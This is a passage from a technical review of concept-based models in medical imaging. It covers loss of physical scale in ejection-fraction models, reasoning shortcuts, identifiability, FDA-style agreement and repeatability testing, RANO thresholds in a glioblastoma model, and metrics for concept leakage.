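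Supervising the volumes in millilitres with $\mu = 3$ reduced the end-diastolic error from 89.8 to 25.8 mL but raised the EF error from 6.89 to 7.30 points. This 0.4-point increase is about three times the 0.13-point difference Han and Kim saw between two runs with the same learning rate. Raising $\mu$ to 10 did not improve the volumes further. Volume supervision also made training less stable, since errors of tens of millilitres are numerically much larger than errors of a few EF points. Two of three runs failed to converge until Han and Kim halved the learning rate.

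These results come from one dataset, collected at one institution, with two or three runs per setting. The encoder was also fairly weak, since a standard video network had a lower EF error, 4.81 points, on the same task. Volume supervision might reduce accuracy by a different amount with a better encoder.

### A concept loss that added nothing

Han and Kim had first tried to supervise the ratio of the two volumes, $\rho = V_{ES}/V_{ED}$, by penalising the difference between the predicted and the true ratio. Rearranging the formula for EF gives $\rho = 1 - \mathrm{EF}$, with EF written as a fraction. The model computes its own EF with the same formula, so $\hat{\rho} = 1 - \widehat{\mathrm{EF}}$ also holds exactly, and therefore

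$$|\hat{\rho} - \rho| = |(1 - \widehat{\mathrm{EF}}) - (1 - \mathrm{EF})| = |\widehat{\mathrm{EF}} - \mathrm{EF}|$$

Suppose the model predicts 1.2 and 0.6 mL for a patient whose true volumes are 120 and 50 mL. The predicted ratio is 0.5 and the true ratio is 0.417, a difference of 0.083. The predicted EF is 50% and the true EF is 58.3%, so the error is the same size. The new term therefore only gave more weight to the EF loss. Han and Kim report that the normalised concept error was low throughout training, so nothing looked wrong.

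An added loss term cannot determine the scale of the volumes if rescaling them leaves that term unchanged. The loss has to include some quantity in millilitres. The end-diastolic volume alone would be enough, because EF then gives the end-systolic volume: $120 \times (1 - 0.583) = 50$. A separate measurement of the blood expelled per beat would also be enough, because dividing it by EF gives the end-diastolic volume: $70 / 0.583 = 120$.

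### How well accuracy scores reveal the problem

Han and Kim conclude that concept accuracy alone can hide the loss of physical scale, but their results support a narrower conclusion, that only a score that ignores scale, such as the end-systolic correlation, could hide it. The problem is clear from both the average error of 89.8 mL and the end-diastolic correlation of −0.22.

The failed model also had no concept supervision, unlike a standard concept bottleneck model. The experiment therefore suggests a risk for models that learn concepts only through a formula, perhaps because labels are scarce, and for models whose concept labels are ratios. It does not show that a model trained on volumes in millilitres will lose the unit.

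Even with supervision, the slope of predicted against true end-diastolic volume was still only about 0.28 ($0.569 \times 22.5 / 45.7$), lower than the 0.36 for end-systolic volume. Most of the remaining compression, which Han and Kim call unexplained, follows from the modest correlation of 0.569 between predicted and true volumes. A model that minimised squared error with this correlation would have a slope of 0.32 and predictions with an SD of 26 mL, not far from the 22.5 mL observed. (Han and Kim minimised absolute error, so the comparison is approximate.) That leaves the question of why the encoder could not estimate the volumes better.

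Han and Kim suggest that the videos lack the information needed to determine heart volume. In a separate set of recordings with known calibration, pixel width varied from 0.011 to 0.061 cm, partly because operators had imaged to different depths. Resizing all the videos to the same grid for the encoder removed any indication of physical size. Imaging depth varied by about 15%, and volume grows with the cube of length, so a heart that looks 15% too long appears to have 52% too much volume. The true end-diastolic volumes had an SD of about 50% of their mean, so this effect could obscure much of the difference between patients. Han and Kim have not shown that the missing size information is the cause. If they are right, labels in millilitres cannot replace that information, and the model would need the pixel size as an input.

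### What other formulas leave free

The same reasoning applies to other ways of computing an output from concepts. The entries below follow from algebra, and Han and Kim's experiment supports only the first.

| How the head computes the output | What can change without affecting the output | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio, $a/b$ | Both values, by a common factor | EF of 58.3%: 120 and 50 mL, or 1.2 and 0.5 mL |
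| Difference, $a - b$ | Both values, by a common amount | 70 mL expelled per beat: 120 and 50 mL, or 90 and 20 mL |
| Product, $a \times b$ | One value up and the other down by the same factor | 4.9 litres pumped per minute: 70 mL at 70 beats, or 35 mL at 140 beats |
| Threshold, $a \le t$ | Anything that keeps the value on the same side | Reduced EF (40% or less): 15% or 39% |
| Learned weight, $w \times a$ | The value, if the weight changes to compensate | 120 with a weight of 0.01, or 0.12 with a weight of 10 |

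A fixed difference between the two volumes determines their scale but does not determine a common offset. If a model divided both volumes by 100, it would predict 0.7 mL per beat instead of 70 mL, and the loss would be large. A model trained on both EF and the blood expelled per beat would have to get both volumes right, because the expelled volume rules out rescaling and EF rules out a common offset.

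A threshold constrains the predicted EF values much less. A model that only has to classify EF as reduced or not could assign 30% to every patient below the cut-off and 60% to everyone above it. It could also rank patients within each group incorrectly.

When the head is learned, training does not fix the scale of the concepts, even if the head computes a difference between them. If the encoder divides the concepts by 100, the head can multiply them by 100. A head with several layers can compensate for more complicated distortions. A fixed formula cannot adjust in this way, so it constrains the concepts, permitting only distortions that leave its output unchanged.

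Han and Kim expect the same loss of scale for concepts that do not depend on size, such as the shape of a tumour. This holds for the lengths from which a model might compute a shape, but not for the shape itself. If roundness is the short diameter divided by the long one, a training loss on roundness fully determines that ratio, which has no unit, but leaves both diameters without a scale.

### Reasoning shortcuts

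A model can confuse yes-or-no concepts without affecting its output. This problem also occurs in neurosymbolic models, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines a reasoning shortcut as a way of predicting concepts that fits the training outputs as well as possible but does not match the true concepts. In its main example, a self-driving car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A model that labels pedestrians as red lights still stops every time. The error becomes dangerous if someone reuses the concepts in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency.

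The overview *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) compares two rules for combining a pair of yes-or-no concepts. The table shows both rules applied to an imaginary knee X-ray, where 1 means a finding is present.

| Bone spur | Joint narrowing | Rule A: 1 if either is present | Rule B: 2 × spur + narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
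| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Under rule A, three combinations of findings give an output of 1. An encoder can predict any of these three combinations in place of another without changing the output, so $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ encoders always produce the right output, and 26 of them are shortcuts. One shortcut predicts both findings in every abnormal knee. Training on all four combinations does not rule out the shortcuts, because all 27 encoders give the same output in every case. Under rule B, each output comes from a single combination, so an encoder that always gets the output right must also get the findings right.

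In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, much as Han and Kim trace the loss of scale to an invariance of EF. In one of their examples, a model must assign the digits 0 to 3 to four symbols, given only that the first and last add up to 3, as do the middle two. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. The researchers' program can check whether a set of rules allows any wrong assignment, but they prove the problem is coNP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case.

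Shortcuts are common in practice. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic model to say whether the sum of three bits was odd or even, using every possible combination of bits. They kept 30 runs of each kind that had learned the task almost perfectly, and all of them had learned a shortcut. None learned one when they forced each model to predict every bit from that bit alone. It is harder to isolate the input for each finding in a knee X-ray, where both findings appear in the same small area.

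Adding a second task can also help, for the same reason that two outputs would determine both heart volumes. In an experiment with handwritten digits, one model had a concept F1 of 0 when trained only to add pairs of digits, 0.38 when trained only to multiply them, and 0.998 when trained to do both.

The most direct remedy is to train on concept labels. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, this raised one model's mean concept F1 from 0.39 to 0.61 but lowered the F1 of its driving decisions from 0.71 to 0.68. Volume supervision similarly lowered the heart model's task performance. According to the 2025 overview, ruling out every shortcut in the worst case requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible encoder may fit the labelled combinations and still get the others wrong.

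A developer without concept labels can train several models to the same output accuracy and compare their concepts. If the models disagree on a concept, the training objective has left it undetermined. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the models may share a bias. For example, several copies of the heart model would probably all predict volumes of about 1 or 2 mL because they all start there. In *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the ideal model divides its probability evenly among concepts that the data cannot tell apart. Many models cannot do this because they predict each concept independently, so they settle on one possibility without evidence for it.

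### When training does identify the concepts

A learned head can introduce further errors. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) studies "joint reasoning shortcuts", in which the encoder, the head or both are wrong but together give the right output.

Rule B shows how this happens. Suppose a model is trained without concept labels and learns a table that assigns an output to each combination of its two concepts. The four outputs are all different, so the encoder must distinguish the four kinds of knee, but it can assign the four combinations to them in any order, which gives 24 solutions. In eight of them, the concepts are correct except that the two columns may be swapped and "present" and "absent" may be exchanged in either column, with the head adjusted to match. The other 16 are joint shortcuts. In one,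 the first concept is correctly "bone spur", but the second is 1 whenever exactly one of the two findings is present. The output is always correct, but a doctor who takes the second concept to mean "narrowing" will be misled about every knee with a bone spur.

A simpler head that can only compute a weighted sum of concepts that are exactly 0 or 1 would eliminate all 16 shortcuts. In the example above, the second concept would need a weight of 1 when there is no bone spur and -1 when there is one, but a weighted sum gives each concept a single fixed weight.

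Bortolotti and colleagues prove that training on outputs alone identifies the concepts under four conditions:

- The input determines the true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the output.
- No joint shortcut exists among encoders and heads that give definite answers.
- The head never becomes more confident by hedging. If two combinations of concepts lead to different outputs, a mixture of the two must not produce a more confident prediction than the combinations do on their own.

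Under these conditions, any model that fits the outputs as well as possible has the "intended semantics". Each predicted concept matches one true concept, though the concepts may be in a different order and their values may be changed by an invertible transformation that the head reverses. The third condition ensures that every definite alternative gets some output wrong. The fourth ensures that mixing a correct solution with one of these alternatives also worsens the fit.

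The EF model fails the third condition because any $\lambda$ gives another solution. The first condition is also doubtful for much medical data. For example, if resizing has removed the scale from an ultrasound video, the input no longer determines the volume.

Bortolotti and colleagues tested the theory on pairs of handwritten digits. When the output was the sum of the digits, a task with no joint shortcuts, a concept bottleneck model trained without concept labels reached a concept F1 of 0.99. When the output was only whether the sum was odd or even, the concept F1 was 0.09, although the output F1 was 0.90. The researchers matched the learned concepts to the true ones as well as possible before scoring, so wrong names do not explain the low score. The result for sums depended on a small extra loss term that encouraged the model to use all the concept values. Without it, concept F1 fell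 to 0.74 while output F1 stayed at 0.98, so a model can still learn poor concepts on a task with no joint shortcuts.

Concept labels do not necessarily determine what the head learns. In another version of the odd-or-even task, the training data contained no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model trained with labels for all concepts reached an output F1 of 0.97 on the kinds of pairs it had seen but only 0.40 on the missing kind. It reached 0.97 on both when the researchers also trained the head on the true digits and correct answers for every combination.

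### Why a volume needs a stricter standard

Accepting concepts up to an invertible transformation is reasonable for yes-or-no findings, because "present" and "absent" can only be the right way round or swapped, and a few labelled cases are enough to tell which. A five-step grade such as Kellgren-Lawrence has 120 invertible relabellings, most of which scramble the order of severity. A heart volume $V$ has infinitely many invertible transformations. A model could output $V/100$, $V^3$ or $300 - V$ instead of $V$, and all three would satisfy the definition, although the last makes the largest hearts look the smallest.

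Han and Kim consider the definition too weak for physical quantities. A volume in arbitrary units is correct up to an invertible transformation, but a cardiologist cannot compare it with a surgical threshold in millilitres. Bortolotti and colleagues, however, wrote their definition for discrete concepts that a model learns without labels, and they expect someone to match these concepts to their names afterwards.

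A model's predicted volumes could be converted to true volumes if the distortion were known and identical for every patient. For example, if a model always predicted one hundredth of the true volume, measurements from a few patients would be enough to find the missing factor. But the end-diastolic volumes predicted by Han and Kim's EF-only model had no useful relation to the true volumes, so no conversion could turn them into measurements.

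## Agreement with measurements in physical units

A model trained on volumes in millilitres can learn the unit, but only testing can show how well it has done so. A predicted volume has to pass the same tests as a reading from any other measuring device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes these tests in *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), its guidance for companies that want to sell such devices. The guidance covers values whose differences are meaningful, such as tumour volumes, but excludes ordered categories, so a Kellgren-Lawrence grade would not count as a measurement.

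Ye, Lim and Huang (2022), in *Statistical considerations for repeatability and reproducibility of quantitative imaging biomarkers*, relate a measured value $Y$ to the true value $X$ as follows:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X + \varepsilon$$

The constant bias $\beta_0$ adds the same number of millilitres for every patient. The proportional bias $\beta_1$ stretches or compresses the scale, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that varies between measurements. A perfect device has $\beta_0 = 0$, $\beta_1 = 1$ and no random error. The FDA defines linearity as direct proportion between measured and true values, which permits a proportional bias but not a constant one. Since a device may perform well only over part of its range, the guidance also defines limits of quantitation, the smallest and largest values it can measure with a stated bias and precision.

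### A worked example

Suppose that a model predicts the end-diastolic volumes of five patients, each scanned twice within an hour.

| Reference (mL) | Prediction, first scan (mL) | Error, first scan (mL) | Prediction, second scan (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 78 | +18 | 74 |
| 90 | 92 | +2 | 96 |
| 120 | 121 | +1 | 117 |
| 150 | 136 | −14 | 140 |
| 180 | 158 | −22 | 154 |

On the first scan, the bias, or average error $\bar{d}$, is −3 mL. The errors have a standard deviation $s_d$ of 15.5 mL. The limits of agreement, which the statisticians Martin Bland and Douglas Altman popularised, combine the two:

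$$\bar{d} \pm 1.96\, s_d = -3 \pm 30.4 = -33.4 \text{ to } 27.4 \text{ mL}$$

If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall within this range. With only five patients, each limit could easily be off by 20 mL or more.

The bias of −3 mL is small only because large errors in opposite directions cancel out. The model overestimates the smallest heart by 18 mL and underestimates the largest by 22 mL. Bland and Altman recommended plotting each difference against the size of the measurement, which makes such a trend obvious. The slope of predicted against reference volume, 0.68, also shows it. A cardiologist using the model to look for enlarged ventricles would get volumes that are too low for the patients who have them.

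The concordance correlation coefficient condenses agreement into one number. Using the symbols from the earlier table of statistics, it is

$$\rho_c = \frac{2\, r\, s_c\, s_{\hat{c}}}{s_c^2 + s_{\hat{c}}^2 + \bar{d}^{\,2}}$$

The concordance correlation coefficient equals 1 only if every prediction equals its reference value. Here it is 0.92, although the ordinary correlation is 0.995. For the earlier model that predicted one hundredth of every volume, the ordinary correlation is 1 and the concordance correlation is 0.002. The coefficient detects predictions on the wrong scale, but it has no unit, so a doctor cannot tell from 0.92 how many millilitres a reading might be off.

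Limits of agreement can be wide even when training has restored the physical unit. The correlation and standard deviations that Han and Kim report for their best volume-trained model imply that its errors in end-diastolic volume have a standard deviation of about 38 mL. The limits would then lie about 74 mL on either side of the average error, when the average volume is only 91.6 mL.

### Repeat scans

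Repeatability is the variation between measurements of the same patient under the same conditions, over a period too short for the true value to change. Its usual measure is the within-subject standard deviation. For two scans of each of $n$ patients,

$$\mathrm{wSD} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_{i1} - Y_{i2})^2}$$

In the example, each pair of predictions differs by 4 mL, so the wSD is 2.8 mL. Multiplying it by $1.96\sqrt{2}$ gives the repeatability coefficient, 7.8 mL. Predictions from two scans of an unchanged heart should differ by less than this about 95% of the time, so a rise from 120 to 125 mL could easily be noise.

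This test requires scanning the patient again, because running a trained network twice on the same file normally gives the same number and doesn't show how the prediction changes when the probe sits at a slightly different angle. Ye and colleagues note that cost usually limits studies to two scans per patient, and that some scans with contrast dye must be at least 24 hours apart. Small studies also give imprecise estimates. By Ye and colleagues' formula, the 95% confidence interval for the wSD in the example is 1.8 to 6.9 mL. With 35 patients, it would run from about 19% below the estimate to 30% above it.

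Good repeatability does not imply accuracy. The model in the example underestimates the largest heart by 22 mL on one scan and 26 mL on the other. Ye and colleagues point out that repeat scans cannot reveal a constant bias, because it affects both scans equally. Finding it requires measuring an object of known size.

Many studies summarise repeatability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the same ratio as the reliability of reference labels, with the variation between scans as the error:

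$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma_X$ is the standard deviation of the true values and $\sigma_\delta$ is the within-subject standard deviation. The ICC depends heavily on how much participants vary. A device with a $\sigma_\delta$ of 5 mL has an ICC of 0.99 among patients whose volumes have a standard deviation of 45 mL, but 0.80 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 10 mL, even though it is equally precise in both. *Candidate imaging biomarkers for PMP22‐related inherited neuropathies* provides an example from nerve scans. Of three measurements, the nerve's cross-sectional area had the highest ICC, 0.89, but also the widest limits of agreement between scans, from −20% to +40%. A measure of tissue composition had an ICC of 0.84 and limits of about −7% to +6%. The second measure would be better for tracking change in one patient,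 despite its lower ICC.

### Checking that the input contains the scale

Han and Kim suspect that their heart model misjudged volumes because resizing had removed the physical scale from the videos. An image file's metadata usually records how wide each pixel is. A tumour that fills 8,000 cubic pixels (voxels) has a volume of 8 cm³ if each voxel is 1 mm wide, but 27 cm³ if each is 1.5 mm wide. Resampling every scan to 1 mm voxels preserves the physical scale, but resizing every scan to the same number of pixels, regardless of the area it covers, removes it unless the model also receives the pixel size. At the largest pixel width that Han and Kim found, the same outline in pixels would correspond to a volume about 170 times as large as at the smallest.

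A developer can test for this by enlarging an image within its frame and, separately, changing the metadata. Geometry determines the correct responses; for example, a heart that is 10% longer in every direction has 33% more volume.

| Change to the input | Correct change in predicted volume |
|---|---|
| Enlarge the image by 10% and reduce the recorded pixel size to match | None |
| Enlarge the image by 10% and leave the recorded pixel size alone | +33% |
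| Leave the image alone and increase the recorded pixel size by 10% | +33% |

A model that never receives the pixel size will give the same prediction in the first two cases, so at least one of those predictions must be wrong. The change in the third case will also have no effect on its prediction. The test is imperfect because enlarging an image blurs its texture and pushes its edges out of the frame, and either effect may change a model's prediction.

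A simpler check, which requires no altered images, is to plot the model's error against imaging depth. In ultrasound, the operator chooses how deep into the body the image extends, and a shallow setting makes the heart fill more of the picture. A model without access to scale will tend to overestimate the volume of hearts imaged at a shallow depth and underestimate the volume of those imaged at a greater depth, so the plot should show a trend. Its estimates may still correlate with the true volumes, perhaps because enlarged hearts also tend to be rounder, but in that case the model is estimating size from shape.

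Phantoms, physical or digital objects of known dimensions, allow a stricter test. A developer can scan one at several depths and check that the predicted volume stays the same and matches the known value. *MRI for biology‐guided radiation therapy* recommends phantoms that other hospitals can buy or build, so that they can repeat the test. The FDA cautions that phantoms are simplifications and may not reflect performance in patients. This is a particular problem for neural networks, since one trained only on hearts may fail on a water-filled balloon for reasons unrelated to scale. The FDA also lets a company restrict the inputs its device accepts. If the instructions require pixels smaller than 1 mm, the company does not have to test larger ones.

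### From measurement error to the wrong category

How much an error matters depends on what doctors do with the number. Glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, is a useful case because fixed thresholds turn measurements into categories. Oncologists compare two MRI scans using the RANO 2.0 criteria, short for Response Assessment in Neuro-Oncology. Tarek, Saber and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, built a concept bottleneck model around them, with these thresholds:

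| Category | Change in tumour volume | Change in diameter product |
|---|---|---|
| Complete response | No measurable tumour left | No measurable tumour left |
| Partial response | Falls by 65% or more | Falls by 50% or more |
| Stable disease | Anything in between | Anything in between |
| Progressive disease | Grows by 40% or more | Grows by 25% or more |

The diameter product multiplies the two largest perpendicular diameters on a single slice. The two columns are consistent for a round tumour, since a 40% increase in volume corresponds to a 25% increase in this product. Either measurement can determine the category, and a new tumour elsewhere is also evidence of progression.

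Suppose that a tumour grows from 10 to 13.6 cm³. This is an increase of 36%, so the disease is stable. If a model reads the first volume 5% too low and the second 5% too high, the result changes:

$$\frac{14.28 - 9.5}{9.5} = +50\%$$

The patient now appears to have progressive disease. If the model had measured both volumes 5% too low, it would have reported 9.5 and 12.92 cm³, which is still a 36% increase. An error that multiplies both volumes by the same factor doesn't affect the percentage change, for the same reason that it doesn't affect ejection fraction.

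Random errors do not cancel in this way. If they are independent and have a standard deviation of 5% of each volume, the error in the ratio of the two volumes has a standard deviation of about 7%. The tumour in the example would then have about a one in three chance of appearing to progress. The chance would be about 15% if the standard deviation were 2% of each volume, and about 2% if it were 1%.

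The rules depend on absolute size in one place. Tarek and colleagues apply the volume thresholds only if the first volume is at least 0.5 cm³, because percentage changes are erratic for tiny tumours. Suppose a tumour grows from 10 to 15 cm³ but a model outputs one hundredth of each volume. The increase is still 50%, but the first volume is now 0.1 cm³, so the volume rule no longer flags progression. This minimum gives only weak protection against errors of scale. If a model halved every volume, it would output 5 and 7.5 cm³ for the same tumour, and the rule would still flag progression. The halving would change the result only for patients with small tumours.

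### Choosing an acceptable error

The FDA recommends that companies set their acceptance criteria before testing and base them on the intended use. When a decision depends on a fixed threshold, a developer can calculate the acceptable measurement error from the number of wrong decisions that doctors would tolerate. For example, if the random error in each volume is about 12%, a glioblastoma that has not grown has a one in 40 chance of appearing to reach a 40% threshold for progression. If the tumour has grown by 36%, the error must be about 1.2% to keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%. The same error limit therefore protects some patients less than others, so it is important to know how many are close to the threshold.

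The calculation is different when the decision depends on an absolute volume. The end-systolic threshold for valve surgery is 45 mL/m², which is 90 mL for a patient with a body surface area of 2 m². If a model has no bias and limits of agreement of ±30 mL, it cannot reliably tell which side of the threshold a patient is on when the reading is between 60 and 120 mL. Errors that would cancel in a percentage change also matter for absolute volumes. The FDA, for example, suggests a bias of less than 10% for lesions from 3 to 20 mm. If that size is a diameter, a 10% overestimate makes the volume 33% too large.

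Such limits are needed even when users can correct a prediction. The FDA expects users who inspect a device's results to catch gross errors, but warns that they may not notice modest errors or small biases. For example, a cardiologist would immediately reject an end-diastolic volume of 1.2 mL, but might well accept 105 mL when the true volume is 120 mL.

A model's error can also be compared with the differences between human readers. Suppose each cardiologist's tracing of a ventricle has a random error with a standard deviation of 15 mL. The difference between two cardiologists then has a standard deviation of about 21 mL and limits of agreement of ±42 mL. A model with the same limits against one cardiologist is about as precise as a second cardiologist. Even a perfect model would have limits of ±29 mL, because the cardiologist's own error remains. Matching human readers is a sensible minimum,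 but not sufficient if the readers differ too much for the decision being made. In that case the reference should be an average of several tracings or a more precise method.

The comparison also depends on how the readers produced their reference. Leclercq, Moreau and colleagues (2026), in *CFB-GBM v2.0*, trained a program to outline glioblastomas. They scored it by the Dice coefficient, which is twice the overlap of two outlined regions divided by the sum of their volumes. The program scored 0.80 against outlines doctors drew by hand. It scored 0.97 against corrected versions of 44 of its own outlines, which five radiation oncologists corrected between them. Leclercq and colleagues attribute most of the gap to jagged edges in the hand-drawn outlines, but acknowledge that starting from the program's outline may have influenced the oncologists.

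Neither score measures the error in volume. Two outlines with a Dice coefficient of 0.80 can have identical volumes if one is a shifted copy of the other. If one lies entirely inside the other, the predicted volume may be a third too small or half too large, and a 50% overestimate on one scan would be enough to make a stable tumour look progressive. At a Dice coefficient of 0.97, the volume can be off by at most about 6%.

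An error limit also applies only to a particular way of scanning. *Delivering a Quantitative Imaging Agenda* describes how the Radiological Society of North America's "Profiles" pair a performance claim with the equipment settings and procedures needed to achieve it. A hospital that uses thicker slices or a different contrast dose cannot assume the claim still holds.

### A model that measures glioblastomas

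Tarek and colleagues tested TRACE on LUMIERE, a public dataset in which experts assigned a RANO category to pairs of scans. They used 361 pairs from 91 patients, and 63.7% of the pairs showed progression. The encoder receives both MRI scans and outlines of the tumour, and predicts the diameter product on each scan and the volumes of the parts of the tumour that do and do not take up contrast dye. Fixed formulas convert the predictions to physical units, calculate the percentage changes and apply the thresholds. A learned head then predicts the category from these results, the time between scans and a flag for new tumours.

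The segmentation program HD-GLIO-AUTO produced both the reference volumes and the outlines that the encoder receives. A volume is the number of voxels inside the outline multiplied by the size of a voxel, so a few lines of code could reproduce the reference labels almost exactly. High concept accuracy would therefore show that the encoder had learned to count voxels inside the outlines, not that it could find the edge of a tumour. Tarek and colleagues acknowledge this dependence between the labels and the inputs.

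Even with this help, the predictions were poor. The table gives the mean absolute errors, which Tarek and colleagues report in standard deviations instead of cubic centimetres.

| Measurement | First scan | Follow-up scan |
|---|---|---|
| Volume that takes up dye | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Volume that does not | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Diameter product | 0.86 | 0.43 |

For a standardised quantity that follows a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 0.80, so two of the three measurements on the first scan were no better than that. The errors are hard to convert to physical units, partly because the model can take logarithms of the volumes before standardising them. If the logarithms had a standard deviation of 1, an error of 0.30 would mean a volume roughly 35% too large or 26% too small.

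Image preparation may have added to the difficulty. Tarek and colleagues aligned every scan with a standard brain template and resampled it to 128 voxels along each side. The resampling shrinks all brains by the same factor, which an encoder can learn. But if the alignment also stretched small brains to the size of the template, it enlarged their tumours too. This would distort the volume in cubic centimetres but preserve the percentage change, since both scans of a patient would stretch by about the same amount.

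To assess the measurements separately from the learned head, Tarek and colleagues also applied the RANO thresholds alone, once to the reference measurements and once to the predicted ones. Their main score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the four categories. The last row is calculated from the share of progressive pairs.

| Method | Macro F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules with reference measurements | 0.346 | 60.1% |
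| Fixed rules with predicted measurements | 0.238 | 64.5% |
| TRACE with its learned head | 0.477 | 54.5% (weighted) |
| Calling every pair progressive | 0.195 | 63.7% |

With the predicted measurements, the rules did little better than calling every tumour progressive. The higher accuracy in the second row mostly reflects how common progression is.

The rules also did badly with the reference measurements. They identified none of the 26 complete responses and missed 41% of the progressive cases. Tarek and colleagues suggest that the experts also considered steroid use, the patient's condition, and disease too diffuse to measure. In the dataset of Leclercq and colleagues, a formula derives the categories from the volumes. A test on that dataset would be cleaner because the rules would always be right with the reference volumes, so any mistakes with predicted volumes would come from measurement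 error.

The learned head did better than the rules, but this is not evidence that it measured better. For each predicted measurement, the head receives the vector from which the encoder computes the value, and Tarek and colleagues note that this vector may carry information beyond the value. Retraining the head on the values alone would show how much it depends on any such extra information. The score also ranged from 0.36 to 0.70 across the five test groups.

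Two correction experiments gave conflicting results. In the main one, Tarek and colleagues replaced between one and eight predicted concepts with their reference values. Macro F1 averaged 0.576 when they made the most helpful corrections first, but 0.392 when they made corrections in random order, which was lower than with no corrections. They had ranked the corrections by how much each improved the score in the same test group, which a doctor could not know in advance. In a second run, described in the appendix, macro F1 stayed at 0.481 whether they made no ranked corrections or six, while random corrections again lowered it to 0.392.

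Tarek and colleagues attribute the harm from random corrections to inconsistencies between related measurements. For example, suppose a model judges progression by the percentage change in tumour volume. A tumour grows from 10 to 15 cm³, but the model reads both volumes 20% too low, as 8 and 12 cm³. The increase is still 50%, so the model correctly reports progression. If a doctor corrects only the first volume to 10 cm³, the increase falls to 20% and the tumour appears stable. Correcting the second volume as well restores the right answer.

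## Information that goes beyond the named concept

Tarek and colleagues noted that the head of their glioblastoma model might use more than the tumour measurements the model displayed. This would be leakage, which means that a concept's representation contains information that the concept's true value does not. A concept's predictions can match the reference labels perfectly even when its representation leaks, so developers need other tests to detect leakage.

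### A leak in a two-concept task

Parisini and colleagues demonstrate leakage on an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the output is 1 if either concept is present. In a knee version of the task, a knee would be abnormal if it had a bone spur, joint narrowing or both. The table gives invented values that two encoders might produce for "bone spur".

| Bone spur | Narrowing | Abnormal | Value without leakage | Value with leakage |
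|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Joint training can produce the last column. Suppose a knee has narrowing but no spur. The knee is abnormal, and a higher bone-spur value increases the head's confidence that it is abnormal, so the output loss pushes the value up. The concept loss pushes it back towards 0, with a strength that depends on the weight $\lambda$. The value settles where the two balance, here at 0.30. This is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so the model still correctly reports "no bone spur".

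The encoder produces a spur score of 0.30 only for knees that have narrowing and no spur, so the score alone is enough to determine whether a knee is abnormal. A doctor would read 0.30 as a small chance of a spur. If the head relies on the score to detect narrowing, a doctor who correctly changes 0.30 to 0 removes evidence of it.

Parisini and colleagues trained a hard model and two soft ones. The hard model's values for the first concept were close to 0 or 1, apart from a cluster of uncertain cases near 0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the soft model's values also varied with the other concept and the output. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they followed the output more closely than they followed the concept. Yet the hard model and the soft model with $\lambda = 1$ had practically the same concept accuracy and F1.

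### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two forms of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a predicted concept carries more information about the output than the true concept does. In interconcept leakage, two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true ones do. Both definitions compare predicted concepts with the true concepts because some shared information is legitimate. Bone spurs, for example, predict arthritis and tend to occur with joint narrowing.

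The concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept $i$ is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(y)} \max\big(0,\; I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\big)$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the output, the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the patient. The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts $i$ and $j$ is

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij} = \max\big(0,\; S(\hat{c}_i, \hat{c}_j) - S(c_i, c_j)\big), \qquad S(a, b) = \frac{I(a; b)}{\sqrt{H(a)\,H(b)}}$$

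where $S$ is the information that two concepts share, relative to their entropies.

A model's overall scores are averages over its concepts and pairs of concepts.

Suppose the four kinds of knee in the table are equally common. The uncertainty about whether a knee is abnormal is then 0.81 bits. The true bone-spur finding removes 0.31 bits of it, while the leaky value removes all 0.81, so the CTL is $(0.81 - 0.31)/0.81 = 0.62$. If the narrowing value leaks in the same way, the two predictions share 1 bit of information and each has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true findings share none, so the ICL is $1/1.5 = 0.67$.

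Nobody knows these quantities exactly for real data, so Parisini and colleagues estimate them from the distances between each data point and its three nearest neighbours, a standard method for continuous values. The estimates become biased as the number of dimensions grows, so the scores are not a fair way to compare a vector of 16 numbers with a yes-or-no label. Parisini and colleagues therefore compare concept embedding models with one another instead of with the true concepts.

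The scores measure how much information is present, regardless of which concept it describes. In the knee example, both scores would be zero even if an encoder swapped the two findings, reporting narrowing as "bone spur" and bone spurs as "narrowing". Concept accuracy would reveal the swap, so the scores can supplement it but not replace it.

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage differently, as the information that the predicted concepts add about the output once all the true concepts are known:

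$$I(Y; \hat{C} \mid C) = H(Y \mid C) - H(Y \mid \hat{C}, C)$$

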